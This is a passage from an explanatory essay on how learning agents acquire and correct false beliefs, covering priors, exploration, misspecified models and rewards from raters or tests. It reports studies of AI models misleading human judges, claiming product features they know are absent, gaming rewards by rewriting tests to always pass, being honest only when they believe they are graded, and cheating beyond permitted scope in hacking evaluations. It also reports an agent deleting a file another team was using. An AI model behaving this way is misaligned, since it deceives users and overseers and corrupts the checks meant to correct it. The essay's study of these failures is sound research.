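3. While the agent follows the policy, "hell" and the ordinary prior predict exactly the same observations. Nothing the agent sees can therefore change their relative weights.
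4. Deviating is worth at most 0.048, because there is less than a 5% chance that it does not lead to hell. As long as the policy's expected reward is above 0.05, the agent follows it.

Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. In their example, an agent gets a reward of 1 each time it correctly predicts a binary digit. If the chosen policy gets only every third digit right, the agent will get a third of the possible reward forever, although it would get half by guessing at random.

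The agent's hypotheses included the truth from the start, and the agent can still become very accurate about what it observes. Its estimate of how well its own policy will do converges to the correct value. All of its lasting errors are about actions it doesn't take. A prior like this is artificial, and Leike and Hutter say we should consider it unnatural. But they also report that nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural prior. They add that the same construction works for Bayesian reinforcement learners in general, with an important exception for mistakes an agent can undo.

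### What exploration costs

The usual remedy for a self-confirming belief is exploration, which means taking actions for what they reveal rather than for their expected reward. Suppose the two-option agent takes the option it thinks is worse on a random 1% of rounds. When it quits the risky option, it is one success short of going back. It needs 2.5 tries on average to make up the difference, which takes 250 rounds. It might later quit again, but on average it spends only about 190 rounds wrongly preferring the safe option. It therefore loses about 37 in total, instead of 0.2 per round forever. Exploration itself then loses it 0.002 per round, because it keeps testing an option it has already judged correctly. It can reduce this loss by exploring less and less often, provided that the number of tries still grows without limit.

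Thompson sampling is a less wasteful method. The agent draws a random value for each option from its current beliefs and chooses the option with the highest value. After one failure, the two-option agent would still choose the risky option a quarter of the time, and it would explore less as it became more certain. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) names Thompson sampling as a way to reduce AIXI's problem.

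Both methods still choose between options according to reward, so they may never test beliefs that don't affect reward. *Learning in embodied action-perception loops through exploration* (Little and Sommer, 2011) instead simulated agents that chose actions according to how much they expected to learn. In environments such as 36-room mazes, the agents had to discover where each action led from each room. The paper measured their remaining error over all rooms and actions, including those useless for any particular task. The most informative action might be several rooms away, so the agents had to plan their exploration as they would plan a route. Agents using this method learned the environments more efficiently than agents using earlier methods, and were then better at navigating and collecting rewards.

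Slivkins and colleagues point out that when an online service experiments, the current user bears the risk, while later users get most of the benefit. Services also can't force people to try an unfamiliar product. *Bandit Social Learning* (2023) studies people who make one choice each after seeing the results of everyone before them. If each person picks what looks best, the group behaves like a single greedy agent and can keep choosing a worse option. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) reports that this remains a substantial risk even if the group starts with many results for every option. Language-model agents can have a related problem when they stop looking for information too early.

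### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

Exploration is much less use to an agent that can't represent the truth. Suppose that an agent considers only two possibilities for the risky option, a 40% chance of payment and an 80% chance, and starts out thinking them equally likely. The true figure is still 70%. If the option pays 70 times in 100 tries, the odds in favour of 80% are

$$\left(\frac{0.8}{0.4}\right)^{70}\left(\frac{0.2}{0.6}\right)^{30} \approx 5.7 \text{ million to one}.$$

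The agent is now practically certain of something false. It would choose the risky option over a safe one that paid 0.75, and further tries would make it even more confident. The results count against the belief, since an 80% chance should have produced about 80 successes. But Bayes' rule only compares the agent's hypotheses with each other, and the other hypothesis fits the results even worse.

Esponda and Pouzo turned this into a general theory of agents whose hypotheses may all be wrong. For one agent, let $\sigma(x)$ be how often it takes action $x$, $Q(\cdot \mid x)$ the true probabilities of the results, and $Q_\theta(\cdot \mid x)$ the probabilities according to hypothesis $\theta$. They measure how badly the hypothesis fits by

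$$K(\sigma,\theta) = \sum_x \sigma(x) \sum_y Q(y \mid x) \ln \frac{Q(y \mid x)}{Q_\theta(y \mid x)}.$$

After $t$ results, the odds of one hypothesis against another change by a factor of roughly $e^{tD}$, where $D$ is the difference between their $K$ values. With enough data, the agent becomes certain of whichever hypothesis has the lowest $K$, even if that hypothesis is far from the truth.

Since $\sigma$ appears in the formula, the best-fitting hypothesis depends on the agent's actions, which in turn depend on the hypothesis it believes. In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, the agent acts in the best way given its beliefs, and it believes only hypotheses that best fit the results of acting that way. Esponda and Pouzo prove that if the behaviour of such learners settles down, it settles into such an equilibrium.

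In one of their examples, a shop can charge 2 or 10 for a product. On average it would sell 34 items at the lower price, earning 68, and 2 at the higher price, earning 20. The shop knows that sales fall in a straight line as the price rises, but the lines it considers are all less steep than the true one. If it always charged 2, its best-fitting line would predict 10 sales at the higher price, worth 100, so it would raise the price. If it always charged 10, it would conclude that 2 was better. In equilibrium, it charges 2 in 35 out of 36 periods and 10 in the other. It then expects 6.7 sales at the higher price, more than three times the true average, even though it regularly charges that price and sees the result.

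Another example is an instructor who praises or criticises each student's performance. Performances vary at random, and the comments have no effect. The next performance is usually better after a bad one and worse after a good one, a tendency called regression to the mean. The instructor doesn't know about this and expects each performance to be like the last, apart from chance and the effect of the comment. If the instructor criticises everything below average, criticised students improve by 0.8 standard deviations on average and praised students get worse by the same amount. The instructor wrongly concludes that criticism works and criticises more. Suppose the instructor also dislikes making unfair comments, and the strength of this dislike is twice the performance's distance from the average. In equilibrium, the instructor then criticises about four out of five performances.

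The instructor could fix this by adding a hypothesis that allows for regression to the mean. Randomly choosing whom to criticise would also work. Criticised and praised students would then start from the same average level, and neither group would improve more than the other. The instructor would still have the wrong theory of performance, but would learn that the comments make no difference. The drawback is that the instructor would have to criticise some good work and praise some bad work.

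Choices can also make a wrong belief worse over time. *Mislearning from Censored Data* (2018) studies people who believe that bad luck makes good luck more likely, and who must decide whether to accept a first offer or wait for a second. They see a second offer only after rejecting a poor first one. They expect it to be unusually good, so an ordinary one disappoints them and they conclude that offers are generally bad. They then accept worse first offers, so they see second offers only after very poor first ones, when their expectations are highest. If waiting becomes more expensive, they end up even more pessimistic, while people without the false belief still learn the truth.

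An agent can have these problems even if it allows for the possibility that its models are wrong. Formenti analyses players who judge each action by how badly it could turn out if the truth were somewhat different from their models, and who reject any model that their observations contradict. They would reject the shop's best-fitting line, because it predicts the wrong sales. But false models about untried actions survive, as in an ordinary self-confirming equilibrium. Caution can also discourage experiments. In the two-option example, it lowers the value of the risky option but not that of the safe one, whose payoff is certain. Formenti proves that more informative feedback reduces the range of behaviour that such beliefs can support, but does not model how players learn.

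A richer set of hypotheses takes more data and computing to choose from, and a very flexible model may fit accidental patterns. It can also include false hypotheses that the agent's own actions never rule out. Suppose an agent assumes that the average rewards of two options add up to 1.2. If the assumption is true, the agent can't get stuck on a false hypothesis, but if it is false, the agent can never learn the truth. An agent without the assumption can represent the truth in either case, but may stop testing too early to find it.

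### When acting on a prediction changes the outcome

An action can also make a prediction come true, so that its results confirm the prediction. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes how this could happen with ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to a patient's blood outside the body. ECMO is demanding and risky, so a hospital might offer it only to patients whose predicted chance of survival is at least 10%. If a model predicts a chance below 10% for patients who have had stem-cell transplants, they stop receiving ECMO and more of them may die. The treatment might later improve enough to save many such patients, but the hospital would have no new cases to learn this from.

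Standard checks may miss such harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* proves that a model can harm a group of patients and still have good discrimination, meaning it separates patients who will have an outcome from those who won't. In a hypothetical example, two equally large groups of patients receive the same treatment, and 60% of group A and 40% of group B survive. A model predicts these rates correctly, and doctors respond by withholding treatment from group B, where survival falls to 20%. The probability that the model gave a randomly chosen survivor a better prediction than a randomly chosen non-survivor, counting ties as half, rises from 0.60 to 0.71. The model scores better because withholding treatment widened the gap in survival between the groups.

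Checking the model's calibration, by comparing predicted survival rates with actual ones, would show that only 20% of group B now survive, not the predicted 40%. But if the hospital retrains the model on the new data, the model will correctly predict 20%. The same paper also proves that a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it is useless for their decisions, because using it has not changed the outcomes.

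In 2020 Juan Perdomo and colleagues gave a general account of such cases in *Performative Prediction*. They call a model performatively stable if it is the best predictor of the data that result from using it. Stable models can arise even when predictions make themselves less true. Suppose a forecast that a share $x$ of drivers will use a bridge puts some of them off, so the actual share is $0.8 - 0.5x$. A forecast of 0.8 leads to an actual share of 0.4, which becomes the next forecast after retraining. Further retraining gives forecasts of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.55, which approach a stable value of about 0.53. If drivers reacted more than twice as strongly, each retraining would move the forecast further from the stable value. Perdomo and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on how errors are measured, retraining leads to a stable model if the world's reaction is weak enough.

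A stable model can be accurate and still lead to bad decisions. In the hospital example, the retrained model correctly predicts that 20% of group B survive. It would be a mistake to conclude that treatment wouldn't help them, because the model doesn't predict the effect of treatment. The hospital needs separate predictions of survival with and without treatment, and it can't get both for group B without treating some of those patients. It could treat a random half of them for a time and compare the results. By the usual statistical standards, it would need about 80 patients in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between survival rates of 40% and 20%. If treatment helps, some untreated patients will die during the trial who would have lived with it, and if it doesn't, the treated patients will have faced its complications without any benefit.

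### When a mistake cannot be undone

Leike and Hutter's exception covers environments where an agent can always get from any state to any other. A Bayesian agent that looks far enough ahead learns to act optimally there, because it can recover from any experiment. Many real environments do not allow such recovery. For example, a robot that tests whether it can drive down a staircase may be too badly damaged to test anything else.

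Suppose that one try would tell an agent for certain whether a new option is better than its present one, which pays 0.5 per round. It thinks there is a 25% chance that the new option pays 0.2 more. It also thinks that the try has a probability $d$ of destroying it. With $N$ rounds left, and ignoring the cost of the try itself, the try is worthwhile only if

$$0.25 \times 0.2N > 0.5dN, \qquad \text{that is, if } d < 0.1.$$

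A longer future increases both what an agent can gain from an experiment and what it loses if the experiment destroys it, so the number of rounds cancels out. If a failed experiment loses the agent only one round's reward, though, a long enough future justifies almost any experiment. Repeated exploration increases the risk of destruction. An agent that takes an action with a 0.1% chance of destruction on 1% of its rounds has only a 37% chance of surviving 100,000 rounds.

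Leike and Hutter discuss BayesExp, an agent that adds enough exploration to AIXI to guarantee that its average performance approaches the best possible from wherever it is. This requires taking actions that it predicts are probably extremely harmful or dangerous. The guarantee is also weaker than it seems. An agent that falls into a trap where every action yields almost no reward still satisfies it, because it cannot do any better from there.

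The agent has to estimate $d$ without trying the action. An agent with a dogmatic prior believes that $d$ is close to 1 for everything it doesn't already do. A robot that avoids a staircase has no experience of climbing it, so its own history can't show whether it is being sensibly cautious or acting on a false belief. Records from other robots, or tests in a simulator, can provide the missing evidence without putting the robot at risk. They can also be wrong about this robot or this staircase, and a few supervised attempts with a safety line would be a better test.

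## What happens when the feedback comes from a judge or a test instead of the world?

In most of the examples so far, the environment determined whether an action succeeded. A locked door stopped the hospital robot regardless of what anyone believed. Many learned systems instead get their reward from a person who rates their output or a program that tests it. Training then favours accurate representations of whatever determines the reward, including the rater's beliefs or the details of the test.

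Suppose that the hospital trains a chatbot to answer questions from staff, and that a rater approves any answer he believes. He is right about 90% of the questions. A chatbot that always tells the truth will win approval 90% of the time, while one that says what the rater believes will win it every time. Checking some answers helps less than one might expect. Say that the rater looks up the facts for a random share $c$ of the questions. Where he is mistaken, the true answer wins approval with probability $c$ and the answer he believes with probability $1-c$, so truth pays better only if he looks up more than half of all the questions. If each false answer he catches also costs the chatbot $L$ points, truth pays better when

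$$c > \frac{1}{2+L},$$

which is 10% for a penalty of 8 points.

This training might lead the chatbot to represent the rater's mistakes as facts, or the chatbot might keep its accurate representations and give answers that don't match them. Both outcomes earn the same reward, so telling them apart requires evidence beyond the chatbot's answers.

### The "era of experience"

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that AI systems should learn mainly from rewards measured in the environment. They contrast these "grounded" rewards with human prejudgement, where an expert decides whether an action is good without seeing its results. An expert who reads a health assistant's advice and marks it as sensible is prejudging it, whereas a grounded reward might depend on the user's resting heart rate months later. People can also supply grounded rewards, for example by eating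 a cake and reporting that it was tasty, rather than approving the recipe.

Silver and Sutton make two arguments against prejudgement. The first is that an agent can't discover strategies that its raters undervalue, which limits what it can achieve. People can often recognise a good answer that they couldn't have produced, so this limit can be higher than the raters' own ability. The second is that an agent which learns only from human thought inherits its mistakes. Silver and Sutton imagine training an agent on the ideas of 5,000 years ago, when it might have explained a physical problem by spirits, or of 300 years ago, when it would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each set of ideas by making predictions and testing them, and Silver and Sutton argue that an agent that can't do this will become an "echo chamber" of what people already believe.

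A single measurement is a poor goal for a general-purpose assistant, so Silver and Sutton suggest a second network that chooses and combines measurements to suit the user's goal. For "improve my fitness", it might use heart rate, sleep and steps taken. Users would also report how satisfied they were, and the network would adjust the reward accordingly. Silver and Sutton expect this to correct many badly chosen rewards but say it can't guarantee perfect alignment.

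In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes replies that an agent can game a measurement as easily as it can flatter a rater. If the reward depends on the steps a wearable tracker records, the agent can earn more by attaching the tracker to a paint shaker. If the reward depends on passing software tests, the agent can replace the tests with code that always reports success. Developers currently deal with this by switching the agent off, changing the reward and trying again. Byrnes argues that this approach will stop working once agents plan well enough to anticipate it.

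Byrnes agrees that agents of this kind could become superhuman by learning from experience. His objection concerns what they will try to do, and it doesn't imply that their beliefs will be false. An agent that uses a paint shaker to raise a step count understands very well what makes the tracker count. But the example shows a limit on what a grounded reward can teach. Rewarding the step count encourages accuracy about the tracker, and accuracy about the user's fitness only to the extent that the count depends on it. Rewarding user satisfaction may not fix this, because a user who sees a high step count may well be satisfied.

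*Satisfied, Not Solving* (November 2026) shows that this problem has little to do with human judgement. The experiment rewarded agents for relieving an internal need, somewhat like hunger, and capped that reward. In both tasks, the agents relieved the need and left the task unsolved, although solving it was the best policy at every setting the researchers checked. When agents could relieve the need by themselves, the signal was worse than no signal. A modest penalty for doing so restored the intended behaviour.

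*Experience Is More Than Reward* accepts the case for measured results but objects that people learn much of what they know from others, through language. The third section supports this objection, because a system can learn about cause and effect by reading the results of someone else's experiment. Human text contains such results, along with past errors.

### Learning to convince the rater

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of training models on ratings, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one language model to read a long passage, choose between two possible answers to a question about it, and argue for its choice. Its reward came from a second network trained to predict human judgements. They trained a different model to write programs, and rewarded it for passing the two simplest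 tests available for each problem. They chose this rule because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own.

They then hired people to judge the models' work before and after this training, on 250 questions for each task. Judges had three minutes for an answer and ten for a program, and earned more when they judged correctly. The table shows the change in how often the judges approved the work, and how often they accepted work that was wrong.

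| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Wrong work accepted before training | Wrong work accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences between chatbots | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models were correct barely more often than before. The question-answering model had become better at inventing evidence and keeping its arguments consistent. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so the judges had to rely on their own tests, and its faulty programs often passed all of them. One program that passed all of a judge's tests passed only 27% of the full set for its problem. The earlier model's attempt at the same problem passed 58% of the full set but failed the first test a judge tried.

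The researchers also trained models on actual correctness. Those models became right more often, and their wrong answers misled people far less. This suggests that the source of the reward caused the problem, since reinforcement learning with a better source didn't produce it.

To test whether their programming model represented its wrong answers as wrong, Wen and colleagues used a type of probe that had detected bad code almost perfectly in a model deliberately trained to write it. On their own model, the probe did little better than chance. One explanation is that the model had no accurate belief to detect, because it was not rewarded for distinguishing a correct program from one that only passes two simple tests. The other is that the probe measured the wrong thing. The original version was built from the difference between "yes" and "no" answers to a general question about whether the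 assistant was helpful, which has little to do with whether a sorting program works.

A later result makes the second explanation more plausible. *Honesty Is a Race* (Taufeeque et al., 2026) studied models trained on automatically checked tasks and found that a probe made for the task could still separate cheating code from honest code. Probes for deception in general did much worse. Nobody has shown that the same holds for the models Wen and colleagues trained.

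### Saying what the model does not believe

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to measure directly the gap between what a language model believes and what it reports. The title comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech produced without regard for its truth. In their experiment, the model is a shopping assistant that can see facts about three products, while the buyer can see only the prices. The buyer asks for a certain feature, and the researchers control what the assistant knows about whether the cheapest product has it.

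Researchers compared models before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. The table shows how often one of these models, Llama-3-8b, claimed that the product had the feature.

| What the assistant knew | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

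To estimate what a model believed, Liang and colleagues asked it a multiple-choice question about the feature and recorded the probability it gave to each answer. They calculated a "Bullshit Index", which is 1 minus the absolute value of the correlation between these probabilities and the model's claims. The index is near 0 if a model consistently claims what it believes, even when those beliefs are false, or if it consistently claims the opposite. It is near 1 if the model's claims are unrelated to its beliefs. Training raised the index by 0.285, and the researchers conclude that the models had become less committed to reporting the truth rather than much more confused about it.

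This is good evidence that the model's reports changed more than its beliefs, but the experiment measured belief by asking the model a question rather than by examining its internal states. The facts were also in the prompt, so the experiment tested whether the model could still use information it had been given. It did not test whether training had changed any facts stored in the model's weights.

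The reward in this experiment was prejudgement in Silver and Sutton's sense, because it depended on the buyer's satisfaction before the product arrived. A rating given a month later would penalize a false claim that a phone supports 5G. It would be less effective against claims that buyers can't check by using the product, such as the claim that a cream prevented a rash that might never have appeared.

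### What changes inside the model?

Whether training changes a model's internal representation of truth, as well as what it says, seems to depend on the training method. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had models take on characters whose beliefs conflict with modern knowledge, such as Aristotle, who thought that the Sun goes round the Earth. They used probes for truth and tests of behaviour to see whether the models' own beliefs changed too. Instructions, examples in the prompt and fine-tuning on sample text changed what the models said but hardly changed their representation of truth. A method that trains a character more thoroughly had a somewhat larger effect. The largest effect was a broad shift in the representation of truth, and it came from "emergent misalignment", in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes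 a model behave badly in general.

These methods do not include training on ratings, but the result shows that a model's statements alone don't establish whether its internal representations are accurate. A model that has learned to say false things may or may not still represent the truth accurately.

*Honesty Is a Race* studied models that had learned from automatically checked answers and had ended up giving the same verdict on every question. A probe fitted before this training and applied unchanged afterwards could still read the correct verdict from the models' internal states. This is stronger evidence than a new probe would provide, because a new one might pick up a different trace of the truth that the original model never used. The paper also describes a similar finding by Shi and colleagues, in which fine-tuning damaged a model's ability to say "I don't know", but a probe from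 the original model could still separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones. However, as the first section explained, a probe can find information that the network no longer uses.

Training can also make a model's behavior depend more on its beliefs about the judge. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compared an early and a late stage of reinforcement learning in the line of models that includes OpenAI's o3. The researchers gave each version different beliefs about how a grader worked and measured how willing it was to lie. In one task, the model had to either falsify reports to a regulator or face the consequences of refusing. The early version behaved much the same whatever it believed about the grader, but the late version's honesty depended heavily on that belief. Such a model may tell the truth only while it thinks it is being graded for honesty.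 If the hospital chatbot were like this, its answers would change when the rater went home, even though its beliefs about the hospital had stayed the same.

### A reward for honest confidence

Part of the problem comes from a scoring rule that many developers use even when they have the right answers to grade against. The rule gives a model 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or for declining to answer. If the model's best answer has a probability $p$ of being right, answering earns $p$ points on average and declining earns 0, so guessing scores better on average whenever the model has any chance of being right.

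Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, ask the model to state its confidence $q$, a number from 0 to 1, along with its answer. Let $c$ now be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2.$$

The squared term, called the Brier score, penalises confidence in a wrong answer and doubt about a right one. With probability $p$ the answer is right and the reward is $1-(1-q)^2$. Otherwise it is $-q^2$. The average is

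$$p\left[1-(1-q)^2\right] - (1-p)q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

Only the last term depends on $q$, and it is smallest when $q=p$. The model therefore gets the highest expected reward, $p^2$, by stating its true chance of being right. Since $p^2$ grows with $p$, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

Suppose the chatbot has one answer with a 60% chance of being right and another with a 30% chance. If it states these chances honestly, the answers earn 0.36 and 0.09 on average. If it claims to be certain of each, they earn 0.2 and −0.4. It still has no reason to decline to answer, but it no longer gains by overstating its confidence.

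Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the squared term alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0. Here that trick earns 0, which is less than $p^2$. It would pay, however, if the designers replaced the squared error with the logarithmic penalty that is common elsewhere in machine learning. An honest answer would then earn

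$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p),$$

which is negative whenever $p$ is between 0 and about 0.65. A model with a 50% chance of being right would lose 0.19 points by trying, so it would do better to be wrong on purpose. Damani and colleagues prove that the method works with any such penalty as long as the penalty is bounded and correctness counts for enough.

They tested the rule on a model with seven billion parameters. Its main task was HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. During training, they removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the model would often lack the information it needed. The table compares the original model, a model trained only on whether its answers were right, and one trained with the new reward. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers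 that were right. The last two columns cover six other sets of questions.

| Model | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Calibration error on HotpotQA | Accuracy elsewhere | Calibration error elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Rewarded for right answers | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Rewarded for right answers and honest confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

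In a separate experiment on mathematics, the new reward reduced calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10, with almost no change in accuracy. Asking the model to think about its uncertainty helped much less than changing the reward. On HotpotQA, this instruction lowered calibration error from 0.37 to 0.34 for the model rewarded only for right answers. *RL-ARC* (2026) starts from the same reward and also uses the model's confidence in its reasoning.

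A model can have a low calibration error even if its confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. If it is right 62% of the time, it could state 62% confidence in every answer and have no calibration error. A better test is how often a right answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one. For the model rewarded only for right answers, this was 50%, the same as chance. The new reward raised it to 69%, so the model's stated confidence then carried some information about its mistakes.

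It is harder to tell whether the model's internal states improved. Damani and colleagues trained a probe on the final layer of the model rewarded only for right answers, and it separated right answers from wrong ones 55% of the time. That suggests the layer mostly lacked the information, or held it in a form that a linear probe can't read. But they also trained a second language model to judge the same answers and reasoning, and it reached 66%. Much of the relevant information was therefore available in the text the first model wrote, and the new reward may mainly have taught the model to use it.

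The reward also still depends on the judge, because $p$ in the derivation is the probability that the scorer will mark the answer as right. HotpotQA's scorer requires an exact match with the expected text, so a well-calibrated model should be less confident about a true answer if it is unsure of the expected wording. If the hospital's rater did the scoring, the chatbot would learn to state the probability that he would agree. Even after the new training, Damani and colleagues' model was often overconfident on unfamiliar questions, and it sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be true.

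### Checks that are hard to pass by mistake

Some tasks have an automatic check that is very hard to pass without being right. The best example is formal mathematics, where a program verifies every step of a proof, so an argument that only sounds convincing will fail. Silver and Sutton point to AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs and then generated a hundred million more by working with such a program. In 2024 it reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A mistaken belief about whether a step is valid leads to a rejected proof, much as a mistaken belief about the corridor leads to a closed door. The translation of the problem into formal language can still be wrong, in which case a valid proof establishes a different statement from the one intended.

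Tests for software are weaker because they cover only some of the possible inputs. Suppose a faulty program has an 80% chance of passing any one test, independently of the others. It will pass two tests 64% of the time, but 34 tests, the average number per problem in Wen and colleagues' benchmark, only 0.05% of the time. Those odds apply to a program chosen without regard to the tests. Training makes a model more likely to write any program that passes, including faulty ones, so the same tests become less informative the longer the model trains on them.

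### Passing the check by cheating

An agent with access to a computer may pass a test without solving the problem. It can use information that it wouldn't have in the real situation the test imitates, which NIST, the US standards institute, calls solution contamination. It can also tamper with the scoring program. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. It also describes an agent that had to free up storage space and deleted a large file another team was still using.

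When an agent cheats on a test, false beliefs about the task no longer make it fail. Suppose half of an agent's programs are correct, and a test passes every correct program and a tenth of the faulty ones. A pass then raises the probability that a program is correct from 50% to 91%. If the agent rewrites the test so that everything passes, the probability stays at 50%. The agent still earns its reward, but it gets no evidence about its code, and training no longer favors accurate beliefs about programming. The porter who opened the locked door for the robot had the same effect. The reward still favors accurate beliefs about where the test is and how the scorer works, because the agent needs them to cheat.

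In July 2026, AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, published a study of cheating in its tests of hacking ability. AISI counted a model as cheating if the model went outside the permitted scope or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. An automated monitor read their reasoning and actions. It could miss cases, so AISI treats its figures as lower limits. All five models cheated at least once, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. When asked afterwards, the models described their actions as wrong less than half the time.

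At least some of these models had represented the rule correctly. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about a prohibited action and then carried it out, while Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions that it treated as acceptable. GPT-5.6 Sol had an accurate belief about the rule, but that belief didn't control its action. If Mythos Preview later denied breaking the rules, it could have been sincere, because it may have believed that its exceptions were allowed. Questioning a model afterwards can't distinguish these cases, but reading the reasoning it wrote before it acted sometimes can.

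## Do language-model agents correct false beliefs by acting?

An agent may not learn from what it observes, even when a test is fair and the agent takes it honestly. Often its only feedback from training is an outcome reward, a single score for success or failure at the end of the task. This score doesn't show which of the agent's questions were useful or which of its conclusions were wrong. *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies how language models develop under this kind of reward when they have to gather information to solve a task.

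In one of the tasks, MediQ, the model reads a short description of a patient and a medical question with several possible answers. It then questions the patient, played by another language model, and updates a score for every possible answer after each reply. Training rewards it only for a correct final answer. To measure how much the model relied on the patient, the researchers replaced every reply with "Unknown".

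| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Score with real replies | 41.25 | 61.00 |
| Score when every reply is "Unknown" | 30.50 | 55.50 |
| Belief consistency | 78.7 | 92.8 |

Belief consistency measures how closely the model sticks to its first judgement. Training raised the model's score by almost 20 points, but removing the replies then lowered it by only 5.5 points, compared with 10.75 before training. The model had mostly learned to answer from the opening description.

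Part of this pattern arises because a model that makes better first guesses has fewer errors left to correct. Before training, the model used the replies to correct a net 15% of the answers it got wrong without them. After training, the figure was 12%, so by this measure the model's use of evidence fell only slightly.

While training Qwen2.5-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model from 2024, Zou and colleagues counted the new medical facts that each of the model's questions brought out and measured how far each reply moved its scores towards the right answer. As the reward rose, the model got only a little better at using replies, and its questions did not become more informative. The researchers call this failure "information self-locking".

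### Why asking and updating hold each other back

An agent that gathers information needs to choose informative actions and to update its beliefs correctly on the results. Suppose that a patient has one of two equally likely illnesses. The agent asks a decisive question with probability $q$, and if it does, it uses the reply correctly with probability $u$. Otherwise it guesses. Its chance of being right is

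$$0.5 + 0.5\,qu.$$

If the agent always uses replies correctly, asking the decisive question raises its chance of success from 50% to 100%, and training will soon make that question more common. But if it uses only one reply in ten, asking raises the chance from 50% to 55%. By the usual statistical standards, detecting that difference would take more than 1,500 trials with the question and as many without it. Likewise, if the agent asks the decisive question in only one case in ten, using replies better makes no difference in the other nine.

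Zou and colleagues tested half of this explanation by keeping the agent's questions fixed and replacing its belief updating with a better method, either a hand-written rule or a stronger language model. Informative questions then correlated much more strongly with reward. The questions had already been useful, but the agent's poor updating had kept the reward from reflecting their value during training.

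They also prove a limit on how fast such an agent can improve. Let $I$ be how much an ideal Bayesian reasoner would learn from the agent's questions, measured by the rise in the probability it gives to the truth. Let $C$ be the total of all the increases in the probability that the agent itself gives to the truth. When both are small, and under several assumptions about how reward depends on beliefs, one small training step of size $\eta$ can raise them by at most about

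$$\Delta I \le \eta\,\alpha\,C, \qquad \Delta C \le \eta\,(\beta_I I + \beta_C C),$$

where $\alpha$, $\beta_I$ and $\beta_C$ are constants that depend on the problem. An agent that is bad at both skills therefore improves slowly at both. The theorem gives a minimum number of steps before the agent can escape, but doesn't say that it never will.

A self-locked agent can ask the right question, get the answer and still not correct its belief. This differs from the self-confirming beliefs in the section on hidden errors, where an agent that updated perfectly kept a false belief because it stopped testing an option.

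### Giving credit to single steps

Zou and colleagues propose a remedy, AReW, that labels individual steps as good or bad. A question is good if the reply contains new information, and an update is good if it raises the agent's confidence in the right answer. Reinforcement learning already calculates an "advantage" for each step, which determines how much more or less likely training makes that step. AReW slightly raises the advantage of good steps and lowers that of bad ones. If an agent asks three useful questions and two useless ones, each useful question gains $\lambda/3$ and each useless one loses $\lambda/2$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. The changes add up to zero, so the agent can't get extra credit by asking more questions.

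The table shows average scores on two of the tasks. In the first, the agent must work out a user's preferences by asking which of two items the user likes better, judged on three attributes at a time. In the second, it diagnoses technical faults. Llama-3.1-8B is another 2024 model, with eight billion parameters.

| Task and model | Outcome reward only | Questions labelled | Questions and updates labelled |
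|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences, Qwen2.5-7B | 18.3 | 32.0 | 80.3 |
| Preferences, Llama-3.1-8B | 11.0 | 73.0 | 77.7 |
| Hard fault-finding, Qwen2.5-7B | 21.3 | 36.0 | 42.3 |
| Hard fault-finding, Llama-3.1-8B | 31.0 | 42.0 | 49.0 |

The gains on the medical questions were 7 to 11 points. Labelling only the questions also made Qwen2.5-7B better at updating, as one would expect if each skill had been limiting the other.

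Some of the smaller gains may be due to chance, because results probably vary by ten points or more from one training run to the next. Qwen scored 80.3 on the preference task with the original labels, 40.0 when the researchers reversed a random 10% of them, and 65.0 when they reversed 20%. Reversing half the labels leaves no information in them, yet the model still scored 30.3, compared with 18.3 for ordinary training.

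The trainer also has to know the right answer during training to label whether each update moved the agent's confidence in the right direction. Part of the improvement in beliefs therefore came from the trainer's knowledge rather than from the results of the agent's actions.

### Seeing a knife and still looking for one

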